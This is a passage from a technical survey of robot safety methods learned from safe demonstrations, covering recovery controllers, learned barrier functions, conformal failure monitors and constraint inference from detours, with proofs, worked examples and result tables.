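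1. Choose a random control $u_\delta$ much shorter than $g_t(x_t)/\lambda$ and apply it.
2. Observe the new state and compute $g_t$ there.
3. If $g_t$ did not rise, reverse the direction of $u_\delta$.
4. Apply a control of length $\eta$ in the resulting direction, with $\eta$ also below $g_t(x_t)/\lambda$.
5. Ask the cloned policy for a control in the new state. If it passes the switching rule, carry on with the task. If not, go back to step 1.

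The time index $t$ doesn't advance during recovery, so the robot keeps using the same estimator until it is ready to continue. If recovery fails and the robot gets closer to the edge, the permitted controls shrink towards zero and the robot stops.

The supervisor never showed how to return to the states she visited, but $g_t$ increases towards them, so the robot can find a way back by trial and error. The search is slow because most random directions point largely across the slope. For an arm with seven independent commands, only about 31% of a step's length points uphill on average, even after the robot reverses steps that point downhill.

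Reversing a control may also fail to reverse its effect. If the robot pushes the cylinder slightly towards a red region, the opposite control pulls the arm back but leaves the cylinder where it is.

### Why the robot stays inside

The safety argument does not depend on the climb succeeding. It needs only small steps, and it is simplest with a single decision function $g$. Suppose that a control can change the state by at most a fixed multiple of its own length,

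$$\|x' - x\| \le \kappa\|u\|,$$

where $x'$ is the next state, and that $g$ has a limited slope (it is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$):

$$|g(x') - g(x)| \le L\|x' - x\|$$

Together these give

$$g(x') \ge g(x) - L\kappa\|u\|.$$

Set $\lambda = L\kappa$, and suppose the robot starts with $g(x) \ge 0$. If the cloned control $\hat u$ passes the switching rule, then $g(x) > \lambda\|\hat u\|$, so

$$g(x') \ge g(x) - \lambda\|\hat u\| > 0.$$

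If the robot has to recover, it applies two controls, and they have to share the available margin. Let the test control have length $\varepsilon g(x)/\lambda$ for some small $\varepsilon$, and let the second have length at most $(1-\varepsilon)g(x)/\lambda$. After the test, $g$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)g(x)$. After both controls it is at least

$$g(x) - \varepsilon g(x) - (1-\varepsilon)g(x) = 0.$$

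So $g$ never becomes negative, by induction over the steps. If the estimated region contains no forbidden state, the robot never enters $K^C$. $\blacksquare$

The slope $L$ can be calculated. A Gaussian bump is never steeper than $\sqrt{2\gamma/e}$ times its height, and the heights add up to 1, so $L$ is at most $\sqrt{2\gamma/e}$. This is about 1.9 for $\gamma = 5$, the value that Lee and colleagues used for Pusher. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the robot and its surroundings, and the method is supposed to work without that information. Lee and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune, and a larger value makes the robot more cautious. If $\lambda$ is too small, the proof no longer applies, and discovering this by trial requires letting the robot run near the edge.

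### When the estimator changes with time

Lee and colleagues state their result for estimators that change from step to step. For the case where the cloned control passes, their proof uses the inequality

$$g_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) \ge g_t(x_t) - \lambda\|u_t\|.$$

This doesn't follow from the two conditions. A limited slope bounds the change in $g_t$ as the robot moves, so it gives a lower bound on $g_t(x_{t+1})$, but it does not relate $g_t$ to $g_{t+1}$, which comes from different data. The example with $B_0$ and $B_1$ is a counterexample because a robot that applies zero control at step 0 stays in $B_0$, where $g_0$ is positive and $g_1$ is negative.

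The proof works with an extra condition, that consecutive estimators differ by a limited amount:

$$g_{t+1}(x) \ge g_t(x) - \delta \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } g_t(x) \ge 0$$

The robot then has to keep a margin $\delta$ and apply the cloned control only if $g_t(x_t) > \lambda\|\hat u_t\| + \delta$. If the estimators change quickly, as they do in a fast task, $\delta$ may be so large that hardly any control meets this condition.

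Alternatively, the robot could stop whenever the new estimator gives a negative value. Its state still lies in the previous estimator's region, which by assumption contains no forbidden state, and zero control keeps it there. The robot therefore stays safe as long as the forbidden region doesn't move, though it may stop only because it has fallen behind schedule. The published loop doesn't specify this case, because it requires a control shorter than $g_t(x_t)/\lambda$, which is impossible when that value is negative.

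### The assumption that safe data cannot check

The proof also assumes that the estimated region contains no forbidden states. The true support contains none if the supervisor is safe, but the estimate extends beyond the recorded states, and the recordings do not show whether those additional states are forbidden.

Suppose a supervisor has passed a post on both sides, and the data consist of two states 0.6 units apart with the post halfway between them. With $\gamma = 5$ and a weight of one half on each state, the sum of the two bumps is 0.583 at either recorded state and 0.638 at the post. The algorithm sets $\rho$ to 0.583, the value at the recorded states, so $g$ is zero at both of them and 0.055 at the post. The recorded states therefore lie on the edge of the estimated region, with the post at its centre, and a robot that moves to increase $g$ steers into the post.

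With narrower bumps, at $\gamma = 20$, $g$ is about $-0.34$ at the post, and the estimated region splits in two. The two recordings are equally consistent with either width. Lee and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by checking the estimator on further trajectories from the supervisor. This check can detect a region that is too small, because some of the supervisor's new states will fall outside it, but not one that is too large, because no safe trajectory enters the part that should have been left out. If anything, the check favours wide bumps, which put more of the new states inside the region. The non-identifiability argument therefore still applies, and a proof that starts from the estimated region cannot avoid it.

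### Pushing in simulation

In the Pusher experiment, Lee and colleagues compared three controllers. The baseline ran the cloned policy alone, the early-stopping controller halted the robot permanently when it came close to the estimated edge, and the third used derivative-free recovery. They varied the number of demonstrations and repeated the experiment ten times, with 60 test runs for each combination of controller and number of demonstrations.

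A run counted as *collided* if the arm or the cylinder touched a red region, and as *completed* if the cylinder reached the goal without a collision, even if the robot had to recover on the way. All other runs counted as *halted*, including those in which the robot ran out of time. Lee and colleagues rank halting strictly above colliding because someone can often reset a halted robot and let it try again.

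Averaged over all amounts of data, recovery led to 83% fewer collisions than the baseline, and its completion rate was 65% of the baseline's. Early stopping and recovery both collided rarely even with very few demonstrations, but with little data the estimated region is small, and a robot that soon halts has little opportunity to hit anything. More informative are the completion rates, which rose for all three controllers as the data grew, with recovery overtaking early stopping.

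The relative figures do not show how many runs were affected, but an earlier version of the paper, *Derivative-Free Failure Avoidance Control for Manipulation using Learned Support Constraints*, gives absolute rates for a comparison over 20 trials. Recovery completed 45% of runs and failed in 3%. Early stopping never failed, but it completed fewer than half as many runs as recovery. The reported reductions imply that the baseline completed about 75% and failed in about 23%. Per hundred runs, recovery therefore had about 20 fewer collisions and about 30 fewer completions than the baseline. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether a collision would injure someone or only knock over a plastic cylinder.

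They also measured $g_t$ during 50 recoveries on Pusher. Its average rose almost continuously, but a few recoveries reached the 500-iteration limit before $g_t$ was high enough to resume the task.

The remaining collisions mean that at least one of the proof's conditions failed. The simulation came close to meeting the condition about small movements, because it set velocities to zero after every step. The red regions may have overlapped the estimate, or $\lambda$ may have been too small. Leaving the joint angles out of the estimator may also have caused collisions. Lee and colleagues did this because irrelevant features made the estimator need much more data, but two poses with the same tip position then have the same $g_t$, even if the arm's elbow touches a red region in one of them. Choosing the features also lets a person supply knowledge about the danger, which the method is meant to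 do without.

### Following a line on a surgical robot

The second experiment was the da Vinci test with the gauze on a moving platform. Straying more than 4 millimetres from the line counted as a collision. A run counted as completed if the tool followed at least 40 millimetres of the line without a collision, and as halted otherwise. The table's figures for halted runs are calculated as the remainder, and its first two rows use figures from the earlier version of the paper.

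| Task and controller | Completed | Halted | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher, cloned policy alone | about 75% | about 2% | about 23% |
| Pusher, with recovery | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Line tracking, cloned policy alone | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Line tracking, with recovery | 52% | 36% | 12% |

On this task, recovery improved both safety and completion. Climbing $g_t$ supplied the corrections that the demonstrations lacked. Out of every hundred runs, collisions fell by 64, while completions rose by 28 and halts by 36.

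The platform moved the gauze whatever the robot did, so the state changed even under zero control and the condition $\|x'-x\| \le \kappa\|u\|$ did not hold. The experiment therefore tests the method outside its guarantee, which makes the fall in collisions encouraging. Halting also gave no protection, because the line could move away from a stationary tool.

But the task suits the method unusually well. The forbidden region started 4 millimetres from the demonstrated line, so treating undemonstrated states as forbidden was almost correct by definition. On the Pusher table, where much of the safe region lies outside the supervisor's corridors, the same assumption reduced completions by a third.

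### Safe states that the robot refuses

Suppose the cylinder slides into the far corner of the Pusher table through a slip that the switching rule did not account for. A capable policy might push it back, but the estimator rejects the corner and $g_t$ is negative. No control is small enough to be permitted, so the robot stays put until someone intervenes.

More demonstrations help if they cover more of the safe states, but the region stays narrow if the supervisor repeats the same few paths. Changing the settings is a cruder remedy. A smaller $\lambda$ lets the robot go closer to the edge, and a smaller $\nu$ or wider bumps enlarge the estimated region. All three changes raise the completion rate by letting the robot enter more states whose safety the demonstrations do not establish.

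Halting is also safer in some tasks than in others. A stationary arm on a table is usually harmless, but an instrument that stops while pulling on tissue keeps the tissue under tension. A state that the supervisor passed through briefly is not necessarily safe to stay in.

### Robots that cannot stop at once

The method assumes that the system comes to rest at each step. A robot that is already driving keeps moving even when no control is applied, so no constant $\kappa$ satisfies the condition. If the state includes speed, the support can still describe safe driving, because a safe supervisor never records a state from which a crash is certain. But the recovery loop fails, because it responds to danger with small random controls and finally with none, when the robot needs to brake hard.

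Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, take momentum into account by judging actions instead of states. They count an action as negative if it leads to failure at once or makes recovery impossible, for example by accelerating the robot past the last point at which it could have braked. A neural network learns limits on the control for each state from positive and negative examples. The negative examples, which safe demonstrations do not contain, come from trial and error in reinforcement learning.

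### Images

Neither experiment estimated a support directly from images. On the da Vinci, software first reduced the endoscope's images to the tool's position and its distances from the line. Lee and colleagues leave higher-dimensional states to future work.

The Gaussian kernel depends on the distance between two states, and the distance between raw images is a poor measure of danger. Pomerleau's image has 960 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. If a cloud changes every pixel by 0.1, the squared distance from the original is $960 \times 0.1^2 = 9.6$. If an obstacle appears and changes 20 pixels by 0.5, the squared distance is only $20 \times 0.5^2 = 5$. An estimator wide enough to accept the cloud will also accept the obstacle, unless the lighting in the recordings varies enough for it to learn the difference. Later monitors therefore compare learned features of the images instead of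 raw pixels.

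## Barriers and monitors learned from safe demonstrations, 2020 to 2026

Lee and colleagues' recovery controller did not work for robots with momentum. From 2020, several groups still aimed to keep the robot near the demonstration data, but they trained a control barrier function on that data so that a safety filter could use a model of the robot's dynamics to choose the correction.

A barrier must be negative at unsafe states, but safe demonstrations contain none. Each method therefore has to generate its own unsafe examples, and the learned barrier depends heavily on how the method generates them.

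### Unsafe labels around the edge of the data

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, assume known dynamics $\dot x = F(x) + G(x)u$. They draw a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each recorded state and call the union of the balls $D$. They then sample states by computer from a thin layer around $D$ and label all of them unsafe. Nobody has to visit these states or supply controls for them.

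Training looks for a smooth function $h$ that meets three conditions, each with a margin $\gamma$:

$$\begin{aligned} h(x_i) &\ge \gamma_{\text{safe}} && \text{at recorded states not too close to the layer}\\ h(x_j) &\le -\gamma_{\text{unsafe}} && \text{at sampled states in the layer}\\ q(x_i,u_i) &\ge \gamma_{\text{dyn}} && \text{at every recorded pair} \end{aligned}$$

Here $q(x,u) = \nabla h(x)^\top(F(x)+G(x)u) + \alpha(h(x))$, so the third line is the barrier condition with the supervisor's own control. The condition requires only that some control works, and the method uses hers. This also accounts for momentum, because if the state includes speed and she brakes before a wall, the recording includes the braking that the filter will need.

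The three conditions apply only at separate points. To extend them to the states in between, Robey and colleagues bound the slopes of $h$ and $q$ by $L_h$ and $L_q$. Every state in $D$ is within $\epsilon$ of a recorded one, and suppose every state in the layer is within $\bar\epsilon$ of a sampled one. It is then enough to verify that

$$\bar\epsilon < \frac{\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}}{L_h}, \qquad \epsilon \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{safe}}}{L_h}, \qquad \epsilon \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{dyn}}}{L_q}.$$

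To see why the first inequality works, take any state $x$ in the layer and the nearest sample $x_j$:

$$h(x) \le h(x_j) + L_h\bar\epsilon \le -\gamma_{\text{unsafe}} + L_h\bar\epsilon < 0$$

The other two follow in the same way. The set where $h \ge 0$ then lies inside $D$, and a filter based on $h$ can keep the robot in that set.

This keeps the robot out of $K^C$ only if $D$ contains no forbidden state, an assumption Lee and colleagues also needed. Robey and colleagues say this is easy to meet by shrinking $\epsilon$ or leaving out recorded states near the boundary, but both require knowing where the boundary is. A smaller $\epsilon$ also requires more data, and in six dimensions, halving it takes about 64 times as many samples.

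Robey and colleagues verified all the conditions on a small example in the plane, where the true safe set is $x_1 \le 1,\ x_2 \le 1$. The demonstrations form a ring around the origin, and the samples labelled unsafe lie on two circles with radii 0.1 and 0.5. All of these samples are in fact safe, since even the outer circle stays half a unit away from the limits. The resulting barrier is provably correct, but it confines the robot to a ring between radii of about 0.23 and 0.4 and excludes the harmless centre. To avoid such holes, they suggest leaving out the unsafe labels around an enclosed area that is known to be safe, because the robot would have to cross the ring to reach any danger from there. Again, a person has to know that the hole contains no obstacle.

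In their larger experiment, two simulated aircraft must stay 0.5 units apart. A neural network learned the barrier either from automated flights or from people steering both aircraft in a browser game, and both versions kept the aircraft separated for every starting position tested. But the researchers used the known separation rule to choose the unsafe samples, taking them from all states with the aircraft less than 0.55 units apart. The experiment shows that a barrier can be learned once the danger is known, but gives little evidence about whether the danger can be found from safe flights.

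Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extended the method to imperfect models and measurements with known error bounds. They tested it with camera images in a driving simulator. This version gets its unsafe examples from the recordings by labelling the states at the edge of the data as unsafe.

### Controls that the supervisor would probably not choose

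Sampling a layer around the data is impractical when the state is an image. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, compress each image into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and learn a model of how controls change it. They generate unsafe examples in the latent space:

1. Clone the supervisor as a probability distribution over controls, $\pi_{\text{BC}}(u \mid x)$.
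2. At a recorded state, draw random controls and keep those that this distribution makes improbable.
3. Predict where each of these controls would lead after one time step, and label that state unsafe.

Suppose a car approaches a left turn in a corridor. Every driver in the data turned left there, so driving straight on is improbable, and the predicted state it leads to, slightly closer to the wall, is labelled unsafe. At 3.5 m/s with time steps of 0.05 seconds, that state is 17.5 centimetres ahead. The barrier is then trained to be positive on the recorded states and negative on the predicted unsafe states, and to satisfy the barrier condition for the recorded controls.

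Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter in two simulations with images of 64 by 64 pixels. In the first, a square room with an obstacle in the middle, the unfiltered controller headed straight for its goal. In the second, a corridor, it drove forwards. One baseline forbids improbable controls directly, and the other forbids controls whose effect is uncertain, measured by the disagreement among several learned models. For each baseline, the table uses the threshold that gave the lowest violation rate. The violation columns give the share of time spent in a collision or, in the first task, outside the room. The correction columns give the sum of the squared changes to the controls.

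| Filter | Room: violation | Room: correction | Corridor: violation | Corridor: correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| Learned barrier | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Forbid improbable controls | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Forbid uncertain effects | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

The barrier was safer and less intrusive than forbidding improbable controls. An unusual control in the middle of the room is harmless, and the barrier can allow it as long as the robot does not approach the edge too fast.

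The room simulation, however, favours the method because its 5,000 trajectories came from random controls and the researchers kept only the safe ones. A control would therefore be rare near the obstacle only if it tended to cause a collision, whereas a supervisor with a goal also leaves out many harmless controls. The corridor data came from a person, so that result is more relevant to ordinary demonstrations. Castañeda and colleagues point out that safety is not guaranteed in either simulation, because training only encourages the barrier conditions at a finite set of points.

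### How accurate the invented labels are

Yang and Sibai (2025) retested the last two methods in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. They were promoting a competing method that infers constraints from the supervisor's behaviour, so they had no particular reason to tune the older methods well. Their most useful comparison is with a barrier trained on the true labels.

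| Source of unsafe labels | Pendulum: collided | Pendulum: succeeded | Quadrotor: collided | Quadrotor: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable controls | 2.8% | 97.2% | 65.7% | 2.8% |
| Edge of the data | 5.0% | 95.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| True labels | 0.6% | 99.4% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

The quadrotor starts near the ground, tilted by about 72 degrees, and has to right itself in time. A barrier trained on true labels could learn to do this. In the pendulum task, some of the invented labels were wrong. The demonstrations were so dense that an improbable control often led to a state close to other recorded states, so the same small region was labelled both safe and unsafe. The edge-finding algorithm marked some states near the pendulum's upright position as unsafe, even though upright was the goal. In a simpler task, where a robot moved round an obstacle, the robot never collided when using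 the edge-based barrier but reached the goal in only 9.8% of runs, compared with 86.2% when using the barrier trained on true labels.

Yang and Sibai expect overlapping labels to be less of a problem in high-dimensional spaces, for which Castañeda and colleagues intended their method. The same retest cannot show whether this is true, because its systems have two to six dimensions.

### The learner's own runs as unsafe examples

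The previous barriers need recorded controls. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, use only the states that the supervisor visited. Their July 2026 method builds on *adversarial imitation learning*. In this approach, a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the supervisor's movements from the robot's, while the robot earns a reward for movements that resemble the supervisor's. They restrict the discriminator to the form

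$$D(x, x') = h(x') - h(x) + \alpha(h(x)),$$

where $x'$ is the next state. $D$ is negative when $h$ falls faster than a barrier allows. If $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$ and $h(x) = 0.4$, for example, $h$ may fall to 0.2 in one step but no further.

The method treats everything the supervisor did as safe and everything the learner does during training as unsafe. The rule is crude because an inexperienced learner spends much of its time in harmless states, and a good learner eventually visits the same states as the supervisor. Training uses stored runs as well as recent ones, so early mistakes remain in the data.

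The learned barrier recognised obstacles in positions not seen in training. An important reason is that its input includes the robot's position and the *occupancy* of the map cell beneath the robot, which indicates whether an obstacle is there. The learner hits walls in simulation and the supervisor avoids them, so occupancy is strong evidence of which one was driving. On the real car, a motion-capture system supplied the obstacle positions. The method can learn that obstacles are bad, but it needs another source for their locations. It would be much harder for the method to learn to avoid a wet patch of floor that the map omits.

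Vishwakarma and colleagues added the barrier to three imitation algorithms. GAIL and AIRL train a policy, while MPAIL plans each movement with a model of the car. Each entry gives the result without the barrier, then with it.

| Algorithm | Simulated runs with a collision | Real runs with a collision | Real runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% → 0% | 10 of 20 → 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 → 1 of 20 |
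| AIRL | 0% → 0% | not tested | not tested |
| MPAIL | 12.3% → 0% | 6 of 20 → 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 → 13 of 20 |

MPAIL's improvement on the real car is impressive, although no collisions in 20 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%. In simulation, AIRL had no collisions even without the barrier, and it had fewer violations during training than the version with the barrier. The learner still collides during training, so the method is suitable for a simulator but would be risky near people. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the demonstrations are narrow, the barrier may suppress safe behaviour that the supervisor rarely showed.

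### Staying where the policy recognises its goal

*To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, May 2026) addresses *visuomotor* policies, which choose controls from camera images. The paper's filter keeps a Franka robot arm in positions where its wrist camera can see the goal and the policy can recognise it.

They reconstruct the demonstrated scene in three dimensions, shift the recorded arm positions slightly and render what the camera would see from each new position. The score of a position is

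$$h(x) = \text{FOV}(x)\; e^{-\frac12 (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

The factor $\text{FOV}(x)$ is close to 1 when the goal is in the middle of the image and zero when it is out of view. The vector $z$ contains the features that the policy's image network computes, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of those features in the demonstrations. If $z$ is two standard deviations from the mean in one direction, the second factor falls to 0.14. Rendered views with low scores take the place of unsafe examples.

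Ahmed and colleagues call their promise an *execution guarantee*. For a set $S$ of positions, it states that a robot that stays in $S$ will reach its goal at some time $t'$:

$$x(t) \in S \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x(t') \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{goal}} \text{ for some } t' > 0$$

They also describe it as a guarantee that the policy achieves its maximum success rate, which is weaker if that maximum is below 100%. Neither version covers collisions, so an arm that knocks over a glass on its way to the goal satisfies both.

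The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Nothing hides the goal at run time unless it was already there in the demonstrations.
- The robot is fully actuated, so it can move in any direction at once.
- The policy can follow any unobstructed straight path to the goal, which they expect to hold only near the demonstrations.
- The function $h$ changes smoothly and has a non-zero slope at the edge of $S$.

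Nagumo's 1942 theorem connects some of these to the filter. Under the theorem, a robot can stay in a set if, at every point on the edge, some available velocity points inwards or along the edge. The theorem doesn't show that a policy which recognises its goal will reach it, so that step is an assumption.

The guarantee also does not follow from the formulas as printed, although the software may be correct. Both factors of $h$ are at least zero, so every position satisfies $h \ge 0$, and $S$ needs a positive cut-off. The recovery controller's constraint, $\nabla h^\top u \le \alpha h$, limits how fast the score may rise, but keeping the robot in the set requires a limit on how fast the score may fall, $\nabla h^\top u \ge -\alpha h$.

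In the physical experiment, the arm learned to sort candy from 40 to 45 demonstrations. When the researchers disturbed the arm and added unfamiliar objects, one diffusion policy succeeded in 45% of runs on its own and 83% with the filter. In undisturbed runs, the filter raised its success rate from 65–70% to about 85%. About one filtered run in seven still failed, and if those runs stayed in $S$, as the researchers report, they contradict the stronger version of the guarantee. The researchers counted successes but did not record collisions.

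### Detecting a failure while it happens

A monitor's task is easier than a filter's because it only has to stop the robot or call a person, and it needs no model of the dynamics. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, train a monitor on successful runs alone, arguing that failures are too varied to collect in advance. Even when a single policy tries to put a square on a peg, the square may slip out early, slip out late or land at several different angles.

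The FAIL-Detect system reduces the robot's recent observations, its planned actions or both to a single score. Its developers compared nine scores and recommend one from a network that learns to transform observations from successful runs into random noise $Z$ with a standard Gaussian distribution. The score is the squared length $\|Z\|^2$. If $Z$ has ten coordinates, familiar observations score about 10 on average, and an observation unlike the training data usually scores much higher. Another score uses two networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained to match its outputs on successful runs. When the second network matches the first poorly, the observation is probably unfamiliar.

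Neither score requires unsafe examples, but someone has to choose the threshold above which a score is treated as a failure. Xu and colleagues found that learned scores were mostly reliable across simulated and physical tasks, and that their system, FAIL-Detect, detected failures faster and more accurately than two earlier detectors. One of those detectors used the same threshold throughout a run, while FAIL-Detect lets it vary because a score that is normal during a grasp may be suspicious while the arm is moving freely.

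### A threshold from nine successful runs

*Conformal prediction* is a way of setting a threshold from past data without assuming what distribution the data follow. To see how it works, suppose that earlier successful runs have given us the average score $\mu_t$ at each time step and its typical variation $w_t$. We then record nine more successful runs for calibration. For each run, we compute the largest excess over the average,

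$$E = \max_t \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{w_t},$$

where $s_t$ is the score at step $t$. Let the nine results, in order, be

$$0.4,\; 0.6,\; 0.7,\; 0.9,\; 1.0,\; 1.1,\; 1.3,\; 1.6,\; 2.2.$$

We want false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs, so $\delta = 0.2$. With $n$ calibration runs, the rule is to take the value in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$. Here this is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and the eighth value is 1.6. The alarm threshold at step $t$ is therefore

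$$\eta_t = \mu_t + 1.6\,w_t.$$

If $\mu_t = 2$ and $w_t = 0.5$ while the arm moves freely, the threshold is 2.8. If $\mu_t = 5$ and $w_t = 1$ during the grasp, the threshold rises to 6.6. A score of 4 therefore sets off the alarm during free motion but not during the grasp.

If a tenth successful run comes from the same robot under the same conditions, its $E$ is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It exceeds 1.6 only if it comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10. Because $E$ is a maximum over the run, this 20% is the probability for the whole run, not for each time step.

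A lower false-alarm rate requires more calibration runs. A 10% rate requires at least nine, and a 1% rate requires at least 99. With fewer runs, the required position is past the end of the list, so the only valid threshold is infinite.

### What the false-alarm rate does not promise

The 20% is an average over all the calibration sets we might have collected, so the true rate with this particular set of nine runs could be higher. The chance that it exceeds 40% is about 7%, the probability that at most one of nine runs lands in the top 40% of the distribution. More calibration runs make a large error less likely.

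The false-alarm guarantee covers only successful runs, so it does not limit the number of missed failures. A monitor that ignored the camera and gave each run a random score would have the same false-alarm rate. Measuring how many failures a detector catches requires testing it on actual failures, even if it was trained without any.

The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, so most alarms can be false even when this rate is low. Suppose that 2% of runs fail, and a monitor catches all of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 1,000 runs, it raises 20 true alarms and 49 false ones, so 71% of its alarms are false. People may begin to ignore such a monitor.

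The calculation also requires the new run to come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, even though the detector's purpose is to notice change. If someone repaints the room or retrains the policy, the tenth run is no longer equally likely to take any place in the order, so the 20% figure no longer applies.

### Unfamiliar but harmless, familiar but dangerous

Xu and colleagues' test scenarios include unfamiliar situations that the robot can sometimes handle. In one, the robot wipes up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. In another, it has to fold a red towel that starts out crumpled next to a blue spatula. It sometimes succeeds at both tasks, though it usually fails at the folding. A green towel is no more dangerous than a grey one, but a score that measures unfamiliarity may be high from the first image. Calibrating the score with green towels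 would help, but the next new colour could cause the same problem.

An image-based monitor can also miss a danger when the images look familiar. If a person rests a hand beside the candy-sorting arm's elbow while the arm works as usual, the wrist camera still points at the candy, and its images look just like those from the demonstrations. The recognition score stays high, and the monitor raises no alarm as the elbow swings into the hand. Changing the alarm threshold would not help, because the score does not depend on the hand. The robot would need another camera or a sensor that detects contact.

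Calibration can even make a monitor treat such a case as normal. Someone who selects calibration runs by task success will include a run in which the arm brushes a person but still delivers the candy.

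## Inferring constraints from the supervisor's detours, 2018 to 2026

Barriers and monitors trained on safe demonstrations treat the boundary of the recorded states as the boundary of the safe region, regardless of why the recordings stop there. A detour is more specific evidence. Suppose a supervisor drives a robot from a door to a desk five metres away along a curved seven-metre route. If we know she always takes the shortest safe route, something on the direct line must be forbidden. Then $q$, the chance in the earlier odds calculation that she would not have taken the direct line even if it were safe, is zero.

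### What an untaken path implies

Let $J(\tau)$ be the cost of a trajectory, such as its length. The supervisor picks the cheapest trajectory that leads from the start to the goal, obeys the robot's dynamics and control limits, and stays in $K$. The learner knows all of this except $K$. If $\tau^*$ is the demonstration and $\tau'$ is another trajectory that meets all the known conditions, then

$$J(\tau') < J(\tau^*) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{at least one state of } \tau' \text{ lies in } K^C.$$

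If every state of $\tau'$ were safe, the supervisor could have taken it at a lower cost, so $\tau^*$ would not have been the lowest-cost safe trajectory.

In the example, a point lies on some route shorter than seven metres if its distances to the door and the desk add up to less than seven. These points fill an ellipse 7 metres long and about 4.9 metres wide. Every shorter route stays within the ellipse and crosses the forbidden region, but most of the ellipse may be harmless. This demonstration provides no evidence of danger outside the ellipse.

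### Sampling the cheaper paths

Chou and colleagues built an algorithm on this inference in 2018. It first has to find cheaper trajectories, and it needs many different ones, because each proves only that there is danger somewhere along it. A path through 50 positions on a floor is a list of 100 numbers, so we can treat it as one point in a space of 100 dimensions. *Hit-and-run sampling* explores the cheaper paths in that space:

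1. Start at the demonstrated trajectory.
2. Choose a random direction, which changes many positions on the path at once.
3. Find how far one can move along that direction, both ways, before the cost reaches that of the demonstration or the path breaks a known condition.
4. Jump to a random point on this stretch, record it as an unsafe trajectory, and repeat from step 2.

With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the lower-cost trajectories form an ellipsoid, and solving a quadratic equation gives the endpoints of each segment. In harder cases, the algorithm finds usable points by trial and error. With enough steps, the samples spread evenly over all the lower-cost trajectories.

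Some demonstrations have no alternative trajectories to sample. If a robot must drive at full speed in a straight line to arrive on time, only one sequence of controls works, so its path doesn't show whether the states beside it are forbidden.

### From unsafe paths to forbidden cells

A long unsafe path gives little information about which grid cells are forbidden. If it passes through ten cells of unknown status, it rules out only one of their $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, the one in which all ten are safe. But if an unsafe path passes through only one unknown cell, that cell must be forbidden. Chou and colleagues therefore hold most of the demonstration fixed and vary only a short segment. When the total cost is a sum over the steps, lowering the cost of a segment always lowers the cost of the whole trajectory, so the algorithm can sample the segments separately.

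Let $o_i$ be 1 if cell $i$ is forbidden and 0 if it is safe. An *integer program*, a search over whole-number variables, then looks for values that satisfy

$$\sum_{i \in \tau^*} o_i = 0 \;\text{ for every demonstration}, \qquad \sum_{i \in \tau'} o_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every cheaper path}.$$

Usually many solutions exist, and the algorithm counts a cell as proven forbidden only if it is forbidden in all of them. Listing every solution would take too long, so for each cell, the algorithm sets that cell to safe and runs the solver once to check whether any solution remains. If none does, the cell is proven forbidden.

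For example, suppose the supervisor avoided two lower-cost paths, one crossing the unknown cells $a$ and $b$ and the other crossing $b$ and $c$. At first, no cell is proven forbidden. If a later demonstration visits $a$, then $a$ is safe and $b$ must be forbidden. Since $b$ also explains why the supervisor avoided the second path, $c$ could still be either safe or forbidden.

The grid limits the accuracy of the result. A path can cross the corner of a cell between two recorded time steps, and the program may then mark a harmless neighbouring cell as forbidden. Chou and colleagues prove that a wrongly marked cell is no further from the real forbidden region than the robot could travel during the sampled segment, which is another reason to keep segments short.

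### Only the outer shell can be proven forbidden

Even with unlimited demonstrations, this method cannot prove that the middle of a large obstacle is forbidden. If the robot moves at most $\Delta x$ in one time step, then

$$\{\text{states that can be proven forbidden}\} \;\subseteq\; \{x \in K^C : \text{distance from } x \text{ to the edge of } K^C \le \Delta x\}.$$

To see why, take a forbidden state $z$ and consider the candidate in which $z$ is safe but every other unvisited state is forbidden. This candidate fits all the demonstrations. It also explains every cheaper path that contains some unvisited state other than $z$. We can reject it only if some cheaper path consists of visited states and $z$ alone. That path starts in a visited state, which is safe, and reaches $z$ from a safe state in a single step. The line between these two states is at most $\Delta x$ long and crosses the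 edge of the forbidden region, so $z$ lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge. $\blacksquare$

A robot that moves at 1 m/s and records ten states a second can prove a forbidden region unsafe to a depth of at most 10 centimetres from its edge. As the time step shrinks to zero, the part it can prove unsafe shrinks to the edge.

This limit would do little harm if the method could prove the whole shell unsafe, because a robot outside the obstacle moves at most $\Delta x$ per step and can only enter by first landing in the shell. But the demonstrations usually prove only parts of the shell unsafe, and which parts depends on the cost function.

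Path length is a poor cost function for inferring constraints. A straight path beside a long, flat wall cannot be shortened, so it is no evidence of the wall, as on the five-by-five grid. But a supervisor who follows the edge of an obstacle from 30 centimetres before a right-angled corner to 30 centimetres after it travels 60 centimetres, while the direct line through the obstacle is about 42 centimetres, so part of that line must be forbidden.

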